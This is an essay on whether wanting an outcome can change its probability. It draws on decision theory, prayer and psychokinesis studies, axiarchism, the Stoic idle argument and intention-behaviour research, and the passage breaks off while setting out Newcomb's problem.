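# Whether preferences about an outcome can affect its probability

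## What the question asks

The question is which connections exist between people's preferences about an outcome and its probability, and how they work. Wanting an event is different from thinking it likely, so a farmer can long for rain and still think it unlikely. But what people want or expect can lead them to act in ways that change an event's probability. A patient who wants to get well sees a doctor, and customers who hear a rumour that their bank will fail withdraw their money, which makes failure more likely. Philosophers address the question in decision theory (the study of the reasoning behind choices) and the theory of causation, psychologists in research on biased judgment, and economists in the study of expectations. It also underlies the current dispute over whether what people want can shape the development of artificial intelligence.

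Much of the confusion around the question comes from the words "probability" and "affect", each of which has more than one meaning.

### Chance and credence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) describes roughly three things philosophers mean by "probability": how strongly a body of evidence supports a claim, how confident a particular person is, and a physical feature of things such as radium atoms, whose decay rate doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. Some philosophers deny that all three make sense, and others try to reduce them to one. Personal confidence and the physical feature matter most for asking what a preference can change.

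Chance is how likely an event is given the actual state of the world, whatever anyone believes. Credence is a person's degree of belief that the event will happen, on a scale from 0 (certain that it will not) to 1 (certain that it will).

The philosopher David Lewis argued in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* that science needs the concepts of both chance and credence, or degree of belief, and he used a coin to show how the two can differ. Someone who is sure that a coin is fair, and knows nothing else relevant, should have 50% credence that it will land heads at noon. If a reliable witness later reports that it landed heads, that credence should rise to nearly 100%, although the chance just before noon was still 50%. Someone unsure whether the coin is fair might instead have 27% credence that its chance of heads is 50%, 22% that it is 35%, and 51% that it is 80%. Their credence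 in heads should be the weighted average, 62%, which is not one of the three chances the coin might have.

Lewis generalized from such cases to a rule he called the Principal Principle. Under this rule, if a reasonable person knows an event's chance and has no information about the outcome, their degree of belief in the event equals that chance, regardless of what they want to happen.

Chance can also change with time. Lewis imagined a walker who enters a labyrinth at 11:00, tosses a coin at every fork and hopes to reach the centre by noon. The chance of success might be 42% at the start, 26% at 11:30 after some bad turns, 78% at 11:45 after some good ones, and 100% from 11:49, when the walker arrives. These figures depend on the layout of the labyrinth and the walker's position and speed. Hope is not one of these factors, but a walker who badly wants to arrive may move faster. Lewis allowed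 for this when he wrote that the facts that settle a chance do not depend on what we think, "except insofar as our thoughts are relevant matters ...". Much of the disagreement about preferences and probability is about when a thought is such a fact and how it affects the chance.

### Preference, desirability and expected utility

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a person prefers A to B when they take A to be more desirable or more worth choosing. Many economists equate preferences with choices or dispositions to choose, while most philosophers treat a preference as a judgment that explains the choice. The philosophers' reading suits the question better because only that reading lets one ask what a preference does when no choice follows from it.

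Desirability, or utility, is a number that measures how much a person values an outcome, regardless of how likely it is. Decision theorists use lotteries to find this number. If a person would most like a holiday in Cardiff, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, the theorist can set Cardiff at 1 and Amsterdam at 0. The theorist then offers the person either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between the other two cities, and varies the chance of Cardiff until the person no longer cares which offer they get. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. The end points are arbitrary, so the numbers show how far apart the options are for one person but can't be compared between people. The procedure uses probability to measure desire, but nothing in it makes Cardiff more likely to come up for someone who longs to go there.

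Expected utility theory, the prevailing account of rational choice under uncertainty, has three parts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022): a utility for each outcome, a probability for each event, and a rule for combining them. The rule is to multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add the products. An older entry in the encyclopedia, also titled *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* and about expected utility itself, uses the example of someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella on a long walk. The table gives that example with two sets of utilities, as if for two walkers, the second of whom minds getting soaked less, compared with the nuisance of carrying the umbrella.

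| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First walker takes the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| First walker leaves it | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Second walker takes the umbrella | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Second walker leaves it | 2 | 8 | 4.4 |

The first walker should take the umbrella and the second should leave it because their tastes differ, even though the probability of rain is 0.6 for both. The probability can also change while tastes stay the same. If a better forecast cuts the probability of rain to 0.3, the first walker's expected utility from leaving the umbrella rises to 7, and that walker should now leave it too.

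Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory is the best known among economists, built the separation of preferences from probabilities into his framework. He divided a decision problem into outcomes, which people care about, and states of the world, which they are uncertain about and can't control. One of his axioms requires, in effect, that a person who would rather stake a small prize on one event than on another should do the same with a large prize, because "the prize itself does not affect the probability of the events". This is an assumption about how to set up a problem, not evidence that preferences never affect probabilities. It suits decisions such as whether to carry an umbrella, since wanting dry weather doesn't change the chance of rain.

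The assumption causes trouble where people can influence the event. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a smoker is deciding whether to quit. Quitting changes how long the smoker is likely to live, so Savage's theory can't treat length of life as the uncertain state of the world, though that would be the natural choice. The uncertain state must instead be how the smoker's body responds to tobacco. Richard Jeffrey's rival theory of 1965 doesn't need this change because it uses the probability of each outcome given the act. Jeffrey treated acts, weather and everything else as propositions that a person believes and desires to differing degrees, and in his theory too, the most desired proposition need not be the most likely. The probability of an outcome may therefore depend on what a person does, but neither theory makes it depend directly on how much utility the person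 attaches to the outcome.

### Three questions in one

With these terms the original question divides into three:

1. Does valuing an event change its chance?
2. Does valuing an event change people's credence in it?
3. Should it change either?

The answers can differ within a single case. Suppose a football supporter watches a recording of yesterday's match without knowing the result. On Lewis's view the past is no longer a matter of chance, so the chance of a win is already 1 or 0 and hoping cannot change it. The supporter's credence in a win can still change, and if hope raises it, that is wishful thinking. Before the match ended, however, the players' desire to win could have affected the chance of winning, because it could have affected how hard they ran.

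The "should" question is partly about chance and partly about confidence. People often ought to change the chance of something they value, for practical and sometimes moral reasons. Whether they ought to become more confident of something because they value it is a question of good reasoning, and the Principal Principle does not justify doing so. But a desire is also a fact about the world, and other people can learn from it. A host who hears that a friend is keen to come to dinner has good reason to think she is more likely to come, although the host's own wish for her company is a much poorer guide.

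### Causes and signs

The host's reasoning shows why "affect" must be defined carefully. A fact can raise a person's credence in an event because it causes the event, or only because it is a sign of the event.

The usual illustration is a barometer. When its needle falls, a storm becomes more probable to anyone who sees it, but the needle does not cause the storm. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, air pressure causes both the reading and the storm, and neither effect causes the other. Pushing the needle down by hand therefore does not change the weather. *Generative Flow Networks* expresses the same contrast in notation.

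*Generative Flow Networks* (2025), a work on learning causal structure from data, gives the formula P(X | do(Y = y)) = P(X), where X is the weather, Y is the barometer reading and "do" means that someone sets the reading instead of observing it. Seeing a low reading changes the probability one should give to a storm, unless someone set it.

The causal effect of a factor is how much an outcome's probability would change if someone intervened on that factor. Evidential relevance is how much credence in the outcome changes when someone learns a fact, whether or not the fact causes anything.

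Any change that an intervention makes in the outcome must come only through the factor being tested. If an experimenter sets a barometer's needle to match the air pressure, storms will still follow low readings. Setting the needle at random would remove that pattern. In another case, a doctor gives patients a useless drug and they improve because being given it has a placebo effect. Studies of preferences face the same problems. If people who strongly want something get it more often than people who do not, their wanting may have helped, or they may have tended to want what was already within reach.

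### Where a preference could make a difference

There are five candidate links between valuing an event and its probability:

- Desire alone might make an event likelier, without anyone acting on it.
- A person who wants an outcome may choose acts that raise its chance.
- A public forecast or a shared expectation may lead people to behave in ways that bring the event about or prevent it.
- The preferences of many people may combine, through votes or purchases for example, into an outcome that none of them could produce singly.
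- Desire may distort a person's credence in an event and leave its chance where it was.

Whether a preference can affect the probability of an outcome depends on the case. An asteroid's path follows from its motion and from gravity, so the chance of a collision stays the same even if everyone on Earth wants it to miss. A sick person's wish to recover, however, can lead them to see a doctor and get treatment that raises their chance of recovery. Because the wish works through the treatment, someone who wants to recover just as much but stays at home doesn't improve their chances in this way.

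Whether preferences can affect an astronomical event depends on whether people can act on its causes. The tides have an ordinary cause, the moon's gravity, but nobody can move the moon. What people can act on may change, however. If they had a spacecraft able to push the asteroid aside, their wish to survive would affect its path much as the patient's wish affects the illness.

### Two opposite errors

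One error is to infer that something will happen because it would be good. For example, someone might argue that two governments will surely sign a treaty because it would spare their countries a ruinous war. The benefit may well give the governments a motive, but the inference also requires that they see the benefit, that they can agree on terms, and that nobody with a veto gains from the fighting. Without these premises, the reasoner is treating the treaty's utility as its probability.

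Even if the future is entirely caused, people's choices can be among its causes, and so can the preferences behind those choices. It is therefore the opposite error to infer that preferences have no effect because the future has causes. Fatalism, the view that an outcome will be the same whatever anyone does, is a much stronger claim than that events have causes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who makes this second error. He reasons that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass the exam, and also if he is going to fail, so he should not study. Suppose a pass is worth 10 and a fail 0, the effort of studying reduces utility by 2, and studying raises the chance of a pass from 0.3 to 0.8. Not studying is better by 10 to 8 if he passes, and by 0 to −2 if he fails. But the expected utility of studying is 0.8 × 10 − 2, or 6, against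 3 for not studying. The student wrongly assumes that his choice doesn't affect the probability of passing, as the walkers rightly assumed about the rain.

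## Whether desire or goodness can produce an outcome without anyone acting

A preference would affect an outcome most directly if the wish itself made the outcome more likely, even if nobody acted on it. This is hard to test in ordinary life because people usually act on what they want, and others notice. A fair test has to rule out these ordinary influences, which researchers have tried to do with patients recovering from surgery and with machines that generate random numbers. A few philosophers have made the related but more ambitious claim that an outcome's being good can bring it about, whether or not anyone wants it.

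### Prayer for strangers

*Study of the Therapeutic Effects of Intercessory Prayer (STEP)* (Benson, Dusek et al., 2006) tested whether intercessory prayer, or prayer on behalf of someone else, helped 1,802 patients at six American hospitals recover from heart-bypass surgery. Three Christian groups received the first names and last initials of the patients they were to pray for. Starting the night before each patient's operation, they prayed for 14 days for a successful operation and a quick recovery without complications.

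The researchers randomly assigned the patients to three groups. Each patient read in a sealed envelope either that the strangers might or might not pray for them, or that the strangers certainly would. Research nurses who did not know the assignments then checked the medical records for complications within 30 days.

| What the patients knew | Strangers prayed? | Patients | Any complication | Major event | Deaths |
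|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They might receive prayer | Yes | 604 | 52% | 18% | 16 |
| They might receive prayer | No | 597 | 51% | 13% | 14 |
| They would receive prayer | Yes | 601 | 59% | 14% | 13 |

The patients who were unsure whether they were being prayed for all had the same information, so comparing those who received prayer with those who did not isolates the effect of the prayer. Their complication rates were almost equal. Comparing the two groups that received prayer isolates the effect of knowing about it, which would come from the patients' own expectations, as a kind of self-fulfilling belief, rather than from strangers' wishes. The patients who knew did worse than those who were unsure.

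Benson and colleagues had no clear explanation for this and thought it might be chance. The p-value was 0.025, right at the threshold they had set for their main comparisons, and an irregular heartbeat after surgery accounted for much of the difference. They also attributed the higher rate of major events among unsure patients who received prayer to chance. That seems reasonable, but anyone who accepts this explanation should be equally willing to attribute a favourable result of this size to chance.

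The trial was large enough to detect a fall of about ten percentage points in complications, but could have missed a much smaller benefit. About 96% of the patients expected friends, relatives or their congregation to pray for them anyway, so the trial compared patients who had a lot of goodwill with patients who had slightly more. About half the patients had complications, so goodwill doesn't guarantee an uncomplicated recovery, but without a group that lacked it, the trial can't show whether it had some effect.

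Other trials have had mixed results. Andrade and Radhakrishnan (2009), in *Prayer and healing*, describe a review of 23 trials of prayer and other healing at a distance, 13 of which favoured the treatment, though many had weak methods. They also describe a trial from Israel in which the prayer came after the illness. In July 2000, Leibovici randomly divided 3,393 patients who had had bloodstream infections between 1990 and 1996 into two groups, and someone said a short prayer for one group. The patients in that group turned out to have had significantly shorter fevers and hospital stays, years before the prayer. Andrade and Radhakrishnan point out that the typical patient in each group fared about the same, so a few extreme cases may have produced the difference. Chance is a much likelier explanation for the result than prayer changing the past, and it could also account for some of the favourable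 results in trials where the prayer came first.

### Willing random numbers

Prayer asks a deity to act, so even a perfect prayer trial couldn't show whether desire has an effect by itself. Experiments on psychokinesis, the supposed direct influence of mind on matter, don't involve a deity. In a typical experiment, an electronic device produces ones and zeros with equal probability while a participant tries to will more of one than the other. If intention changes the probability, the proportion of ones should differ from 50% by more than luck would explain.

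Bösch, Steinkamp and Boller (2006), in *Examining Psychokinesis*, combined 380 of these studies and found a statistically significant but very small overall effect. Larger studies tended to find smaller effects, and the results varied greatly from study to study. Their simulation showed that publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish striking results and leave others unpublished, could in principle produce all three findings.

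Publication bias makes the measured effect shrink as studies get larger. If a proportion p of N random bits goes the intended way, the usual test statistic is z = 2√N(p − 0.5), and researchers generally call a result significant when z is above about 1.96. To reach that threshold, p must be almost 60% in a study of 100 bits, 51% in a study of 10,000, and only 50.1% in a study of a million. If mainly significant results are published, published effects will be larger in small studies than in large ones, even if nobody has ever influenced a bit.

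Radin, Nelson and colleagues replied in the same journal issue with *Reexamining Psychokinesis*, arguing that the effect is real and rejecting the assumption that intention acts equally on every bit. They asked readers to imagine 1,000 experienced meditators who each spend weeks preparing to influence a single bit, with a scholarship at stake, and a student told to influence 1,000 bits that a machine generates in a millisecond. Both experiments yield 1,000 bits, but if mental effort matters, it would be strange to expect the same effect from both.

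Radin and colleagues also criticized the simulation. It implied 1,544 unpublished studies, whereas their own survey of researchers suggested about 59, and it reproduced less than half of the variation between the real studies. Finally, they pointed to four experiments with more than 320 times as much data as all the other studies combined. In these, participants' intentions seemed to shift the results in the opposite direction to the one intended, with a z of −4.03. By the formula above, that is a shift of about three bits in a million. The device generated bits 10,000 times faster than earlier ones, and Radin and colleagues took the reversal as evidence that the effect depends on how fast the bits are generated.

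The criticism of the simulation has some force, although the survey was an informal one of an online discussion group. The main difficulty is that the critics' explanation predicts the same pattern as publication bias. If studies tend to reach about the same z-score however many bits (N) they use, the effect per bit must shrink in proportion to 1/√N, as it also does when journals select for significance. The pattern therefore can't show which explanation is right. Also, an influence that sometimes pushes events away from what people want would be a poor reason to expect a wish to come true.

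New experiments are more informative if they report their results whatever they are. Laboratories at Princeton, Freiburg and Giessen tried to repeat a well-known Princeton experiment, using 227 participants and more than two million trials, but failed to confirm its result. Maier, Dechamps and Pflitsch then ran a much larger online test with 12,571 people in Germany, Spain and Italy (*Intentional Observer Effects on Quantum Randomness*, 2018).

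Each participant listened to a two-minute relaxation exercise meant to make them optimistic, then watched 100 pictures with sounds. Before each picture, a quantum device chose at random whether it would be pleasant, such as a cute animal, or unpleasant, such as an attacking predator. If a preference for pleasant things could affect the device, pleasant pictures should have come up more than half the time. They came up 50.02% of the time. The standard error, based on the variation between participants, is about 0.045 percentage points, so the result is hard to reconcile with an average shift of much more than a tenth of a point. More optimistic participants did not get pleasant pictures more often than the rest.

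The researchers had decided in advance to keep collecting data until the Bayes factor reached 10 in either direction. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. Theirs ended at 10.07 in favour of no effect, so the data were about ten times as probable if there was no effect as if there was the kind of small effect the researchers had specified.

Participants only watched, and nobody told them to influence anything. Maier and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation, because most earlier experiments gave people an explicit goal. But the design is close to ideal for testing whether merely valuing an outcome changes its chance, since nearly everyone would rather see a kitten than a weapon pointed at them.

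After seeing the null result, Maier and colleagues noticed that the running total had swung up and down during the study. They fitted a decaying wave to it and found a higher frequency than in one set of simulated data with no observers. They speculated that a real mental influence had appeared and that a physical process had then cancelled it, but they did not count this as evidence for psychokinesis.

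In a commentary on *Intentional Observer Effects on Quantum Randomness*, the physicist Hartmut Grote (2018) explained that a single simulated data set cannot show how often chance alone produces waves like those in the participants' results. He shuffled the results into 1,000 random orders, which destroys any real pattern over time, and fitted the same kind of curve to each. The curve fitted 858 of the shuffled sets at least as well as it had fitted the original, and in 282 of those 858 the wave had a higher frequency. Chance alone would therefore give a wave at least that fast about a third of the time.

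### Goodness as an explanation

All these experiments test whether a person's wish can change an outcome. The philosopher John Leslie proposes instead that the universe exists because it ought to, which doesn't require anyone to wish for it. This view, called axiarchism, meaning rule by value, goes back to Plato.

Leslie (1978), in *Efforts to Explain all Existence*, argues that even if nothing existed, a good universe would be possible and it would be better if there were one. He calls this an ethical requirement, though not a duty, since there would be nobody to have one. He suggests that such a requirement might be enough, by itself, to make the universe exist. He does not claim to prove this, and he accepts that nothing in the meaning of "ethical requirement" guarantees any power to create, but he argues that nothing rules such power out either. He offers no mechanism. In his view, a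 strong enough requirement simply is or isn't sufficient, as two patches of colour simply do or don't match.

The philosopher J. L. Mackie found no contradiction in the theory and thought it was a strong rival to belief in a benevolent creator, but he rejected it because he did not believe in objective values. Leslie reports in Lougheed (2025), *An interview with John Leslie*, that Mackie thought people who feel that something is objectively required are feeling demands they have absorbed from other people and from institutions. If Mackie is right, there were no ethical requirements before there were people to make demands, so none could have created the universe.

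Even someone who believes in objective values has to explain why the world isn't better. Puccetti objects in *Does the Universe exist because it ought to?* (1993) that it certainly could be. Leslie replies that ethical requirements conflict and that stronger ones overrule weaker ones. The need for people to make free decisions, for example, may overrule the need for peace. In *Infinity and the Problem of Evil* (2019) he adds that our universe may be one of countless universes within an infinite mind, and far from the best of them. These replies may answer the objection, but they make the theory useless for prediction, because if any evil might be necessary for some greater good that nobody can see, knowing that an event would be good gives no reason to expect it.

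Parfit (1998), in *Why Anything? Why This?*, a two-part essay in the *London Review of Books*, divides axiarchism into three claims: that it would be best if reality were a certain way, that reality is that way, and that its being best explains why. He thinks the third claim makes sense, because if reality were the best it could be, this would be a staggering coincidence unless its goodness helped explain it. But he can't accept that reality is the best it could be, because the world seems to contain so much pointless suffering.

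Parfit then generalises the idea. Reality might be as it is because it has some other special feature, such as being the simplest possibility or the fullest, in which every possible world exists. He calls a feature that explains reality in this way a Selector. Some features are implausible Selectors. If exactly 58 worlds existed, it would be more reasonable to think that the number just happened to be 58 than that some special property of 58 explained it. Parfit also distinguishes features that settle which possibility is real from features that only make a possibility more likely. If goodness only made a possibility more likely, value would affect probability in a fairly literal sense, though at the level of reality as a whole.

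Leslie thinks that if goodness has creative power, it has that power necessarily. Parfit answers that one can easily conceive of goodness lacking this power, since it so plainly seems to lack it. He also argues that no Selector can give itself the power to determine outcomes, because it can't determine anything until it has that power.

Roberts (2014), in *Axiarchism and Selectors*, defends Leslie's side. He argues that goodness is the only Selector with a built-in connection to existence. Calling a world full or simple only describes it, but calling it the best implies that it ought to exist, and on his view the authority of an "ought" needs no further backing. This does explain why philosophers looking for an ultimate explanation have so often turned to ethics. But a requirement can have authority without the power to bring anything about. A debtor may have a real obligation to repay a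 loan and still never repay it. Critics doubt exactly this step from "ought to exist" to "exists", and Roberts himself calls the proposal extraordinary.

Thomas Nagel's proposal in *Mind and Cosmos* is more about events inside the universe. Nagel doubts that physics and evolution by natural selection can fully explain consciousness, reason and value. He suggests that there may also be teleological laws, which favour certain results without any being intending them. Some later states of the world would then have "a significantly higher probability than is entailed by the laws of physics alone", according to a passage that the physicist Sean Carroll quotes in a discussion of the book. Lott (2014) explains in *Explaining Value* that value is the goal in this account, and that it helps explain why living things appeared and evolved into creatures able to recognise it.

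This is a claim about chance, so in principle it could be tested by calculating how probable life and consciousness are under physics alone and showing that the real probability is higher. Nobody can yet do that calculation. Critics also object to Nagel's starting point, that such remarkable results must have been likely all along. They argue that improbable things happen, and that a universe this old and large has had a great many opportunities for them.

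### From what is good to what people want

None of these philosophical views gives much reason to think that a particular future event becomes more likely because people value it. Parfit's Selectors are meant to explain why reality as a whole is one way rather than another, and we can't infer from them whether it will rain on Tuesday. If reality were as good as possible, and people were good judges of what that involved, their hopes might be some evidence of what would happen, but they would not affect it, just as a barometer reading does not affect the weather.

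Nagel's laws would favour the development of life and of minds that can recognise value. They would have operated long before humans wished for anything, and nothing in the proposal implies that they respond to wishes now.

In Leslie's theory, a wish could count indirectly. If it is good for people to get what they want, then wanting something adds a little to the case for its existence. But the ethical requirements in his theory hold whether or not anyone cares about them, and he accepts that many of them have no power and leave room for moral effort. One of his examples of an ethical need is a starving girl's need for food, which he describes as giving other people a duty to feed her.

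## How preferences change outcomes through choices, and when they only predict them

If wishing has no power by itself, a preference can still change an outcome by changing what people do. An ancient argument is meant to rule out even that. Cicero's *De Fato*, which he wrote in 44 BC and H. Rackham translated in 1942, gives it as a piece of reasoning about someone who is ill:

1. If it is fated that you will recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
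2. If it is fated that you will not recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. Either it is fated that you will recover or it is fated that you will not.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Philosophers called this the idle argument because anyone who lived by it would never do anything. The student who decided not to study because he would pass or fail anyway reasoned the same way.

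### The error in "whether or not"

The third premise can be true without causing a problem. The problem lies in the words "whether or not", which Ferreira (2012) analyses closely in *Is Diogenianus … a Source for Chrysippus' Reply to the Idle Argument?*. They imply that a patient fated to recover would do so even without the doctor, so the call is not necessary, and that a patient fated not to recover would stay ill even with the doctor, so the call is not sufficient. Fate alone supports neither claim, because the fact that someone will recover does not settle what would have happened if they had not called the doctor.

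Cicero noticed that the argument doesn't need to assume fate. It can assume instead that the statement "you will recover" has been either true or false from all eternity, and the remaining steps are the same. This version has the same gap, because a true statement about what will happen is not a statement about what would happen in other circumstances.

Origen makes the error obvious with a parody in *Contra Celsum*, a third-century defence of Christianity. If it is decreed that you will have children, you will have them whether or not you sleep with a woman. If it is decreed that you will not, you will have none either way, so there is no point in sleeping with a woman. The parody convinces nobody because everyone knows that having children depends on sex. The medical version sounds better only because recovery depends less closely on seeing a doctor.

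Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in Athens in the third century BC, believed that fate governs everything, so he had to answer the argument. He replied that the recovery and the call are fated together, or "condestinate" in Rackham's translation. If Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, one can't add "whether or not Laius sleeps with a woman". Similarly, Milo can't wrestle at Olympia without an opponent.

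Both examples are easier than the case Chrysippus needed, because wrestling is impossible without an opponent, whereas patients do sometimes recover without a doctor. In *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism*, Hildebrandt (2022) concludes that Chrysippus's reply must cover every cause that a particular recovery depends on, not only those that any recovery would require. On that reading, the reply works for the patient too, because if this patient will recover because of the treatment, fate also includes the call to the doctor.

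Diogenianus, an ancient critic of the Stoics, preserved a further part of Chrysippus's reasoning that directly concerns wanting. In Ferreira's translation, "many things cannot take place without our wanting them" and working hard for them. For example, a coat survives because its owner looks after it. If someone predicts that the boxer Hegesarchus will leave the ring without a scratch, it would be absurd for Hegesarchus to drop his guard because of this, since the forecaster based the prediction on how well Hegesarchus guards himself.

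Chrysippus also allowed that some events are fated "simply". His example, according to Cicero, was that Socrates will die on a certain day whatever he does. Susanne Bobzien objected that one reading of this revives the idle argument, because any sick person could say that their own death might be one of the simple ones. To avoid this problem, Ferreira treats "simple" as a word for loose descriptions of events. "Socrates will die on that day" leaves out how he dies and so fits many histories, but the death itself still has causes.

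### Determinism, fatalism and freedom

Chrysippus was a determinist but not a fatalist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Causal Determinism*, fatalists believe that something like a god's will or foreknowledge guarantees an outcome, rather than natural causes. Determinists hold that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything, including human choices.

Causal determinism and fatalism differ over what would have happened if people had acted differently. O'Keefe (2016), in *The Stoics on Fate and Freedom*, gives the example of someone bitten by a venomous snake. Even if it is causally determined that the victim will go to hospital and survive, it can still be true that the victim would die without going. A fatalist has to deny this and hold that the outcome would be the same whatever people did, so a victim who stayed at home would survive some other way.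 Anyone who infers from the causes already at work that the future of AI is fixed whatever people want needs the same fatalist premise, which is stronger than causal determinism.

The Stoics weakened their own case when they compared a human being to a dog tied to a cart, which ends up in the same place whether it trots along willingly or is dragged. That sounds like fatalism. O'Keefe thinks it is inconsistent with the rest of what Chrysippus believed, and reads the image as a point about attitude: since fate includes even a person's resistance, resisting achieves nothing except misery.

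Thinking a decision through can still affect the outcome if determinism is true, for the same reason that acting can. Someone who weighs up a job offer will tend to decide better than someone who flips a coin. If it is determined that the person weighing the offer will accept it, the weighing may be part of what causes them to accept.

Many philosophers have felt that this reply preserves the usefulness of action but gives up something more important, our power over what we do. Carneades, who led Plato's Academy in the second century BC, argued that if every event follows from a connected set of earlier causes, then necessity produces everything and nothing is in our power. Since some things are in our power, he concluded that not everything happens by fate. Chrysippus had earlier defended responsibility by comparing people to a cylinder on a slope. The cylinder may need a push to start,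 but it rolls because of its own shape, just as people act from their own characters. Cicero found this promising but not enough, because an action hardly seems up to a person who could not have done anything else.

The Stoics denied that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise. O'Keefe illustrates their view with a virtuous father who has promised his daughter a piece of cake. He can't bring himself to cheat her of it, and being able to would be a flaw in him. Whether that is convincing depends on what one thinks praise and blame are for. But this dispute is about whether the patient deserves credit for calling the doctor, and the treatment works equally well either way. A preference can affect an outcome even if the preference itself was caused, as long as the choice it leads to makes a difference.

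Hildebrandt finds a more cautious argument in Alexander of Aphrodisias, who wrote against the Stoics around AD 200. If determinism is false and people believe it, some of them may become lazy, and they and others will suffer for it. If determinism is true and people don't believe it, they lose nothing, because they will do what they were always going to do. So it is safer not to believe it. This may be good advice about what to teach people, but it isn't evidence that determinism is false. It also relies on the assumption that what people do affects how things turn out, which contradicts the idle argument.

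### How much difference a preference makes

Chrysippus's reply shows that wanting to recover can matter, but not how much. Suppose a patient recovers with probability 0.9 if they call a doctor and 0.5 if they don't. A patient who wants to live calls with probability 0.95, and one who doesn't care either way calls with probability 0.2. Their chances of recovery are then:

- Wants to live: 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.88
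- Indifferent: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58

The preference raises the chance of recovery by 0.30. It raises the probability of a call by 0.75, a call raises the probability of recovery by 0.4, and 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30. For any choice between two options, the general rule is:

effect of the preference on the outcome = effect of the preference on the choice × effect of the choice on the outcome

If either number on the right is zero, so is the product. Wanting to live doesn't help a patient who is too ill to reach the phone, or one whose disease no doctor can treat, at least by this route. In a large election the second number is usually tiny, however much the voter cares, because one vote seldom decides the result.

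The product can also be negative. If the doctor's only remedy is bloodletting, which cuts the chance of recovery from 0.5 to 0.3, then the wish to live lowers it by 0.15. The effect of a stronger desire is also limited, because even someone who wants to live ten times as much can't call with a probability above 1, so calling can't raise their chance of recovery above 0.9.

The rule assumes that the preference affects the outcome only through this one choice and that the doctor helps both kinds of patient equally. A patient who wants to live may also take the pills, which would make the true effect larger. The figures must also compare the same patient's chances of recovery with and without the call. If the sickest people are the most likely to call, hospital records may show that callers recover less often than everyone else, even though calling helped every one of them.

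### What happens when researchers change what people intend

To find out how far wanting something changes behaviour, psychologists have mostly studied intentions, which are decisions to do something, and attitudes, which in this research are people's judgments of how good or bad it would be to do it. Intentions are a step nearer to the act, so attitudes are closer to preferences.

People who intend to do something tend to do it. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, put the average correlation at 0.42 across 465 studies. But people often intend to do what they already do, and the correlation falls to 0.22 once researchers allow for past behaviour. It also takes an experiment to show how much behaviour would change if someone changed the intention, because a correlation can't show this, as Sheeran and Webb (2016) point out in *The Intention-Behavior Gap*.

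A 2018 experiment by Norman and colleagues shows the method. About a month before new students started at a British university, the researchers sent a randomly chosen group of them messages designed to discourage binge drinking. Those students formed weaker intentions to binge than the rest and reported drinking less over their first six months.

*Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combined 47 experiments in which random assignment produced a significant difference in intentions and researchers then measured behaviour. On average, the treated and comparison groups differed by 0.66 standard deviations in intentions and 0.36 in behaviour, so a medium-to-large change in what people meant to do led to a small-to-medium change in what they did. If behaviour follows a bell curve, a difference of 0.36 means that a random person from the treated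 group does more than a random person from the comparison group about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

Conner and Norman still call this the most comprehensive review of its kind. They also cite two later reviews of intentions, by Rhodes and Dickau (2012) and McDermott and colleagues (2016), and one of attitudes, by Sheeran and colleagues (2016).

| Review | Interventions | What they changed | Size of that change (d) | Change in behaviour (d) |
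|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and Sheeran | 47 | Intentions, many behaviours | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Rhodes and Dickau | 11 | Intentions to exercise | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| McDermott and colleagues | 25 | Intentions to exercise or eat well | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Sheeran and colleagues | 87 | Attitudes | 0.47 | 0.38 |

All four point in the same direction, so preferences clearly have some effect on choices, but the size of that effect is less certain. Webb and Sheeran also found 15 experiments that had failed to shift intentions (d = 0.07), yet behaviour in these still changed by 0.20. Some of the behaviour change in the experiments that did shift intentions therefore probably had other causes, such as the treatment making people more confident that they could do the thing. However, experiments that shifted intentions more also tended to shift behaviour more, with a correlation of 0.57. One would expect this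 if intentions caused much of the change in behaviour, though nobody randomly assigned experiments to have large or small effects on intentions.

Changing people's intentions changed their behaviour less when they had little control over it, when it was habitual, and when researchers waited more than about eleven weeks to measure it. Studies outside the laboratory find a weaker link between health intentions and behaviour among poorer people, perhaps because the same goal is harder to reach with less money and time.

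Whether people do an activity correlates more strongly with how pleasant they think it is (0.30) than with how beneficial they think it is (0.19). If someone values their health a great deal but hates going to the gym, the dislike may influence what they do more than their concern for their health.

Researchers still disagree about how much a changed intention matters without a measure of behaviour. Dablander and colleagues criticised a study of climate messages on these grounds. In *Reply to Dablander et al*, Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025) agreed that changing behaviour was a key goal but said it was not the only valid one. Intentions alone are not enough to show how preferences affect outcomes, though, because much of the change in intention never carries over into behaviour. Even when behaviour does change, we need separate evidence of how much it affects the outcome, such as medical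 evidence of how much exercise helps the heart.

### Newcomb's problem

In the doctor example, the choice causes the outcome. A choice, or the preference behind it, can also be a good sign of an outcome that the choice does not cause. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb invented and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

A person faces two boxes. One is transparent and contains $1,000. The other is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already predicted the choice, and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted that the person would take that box alone.

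| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

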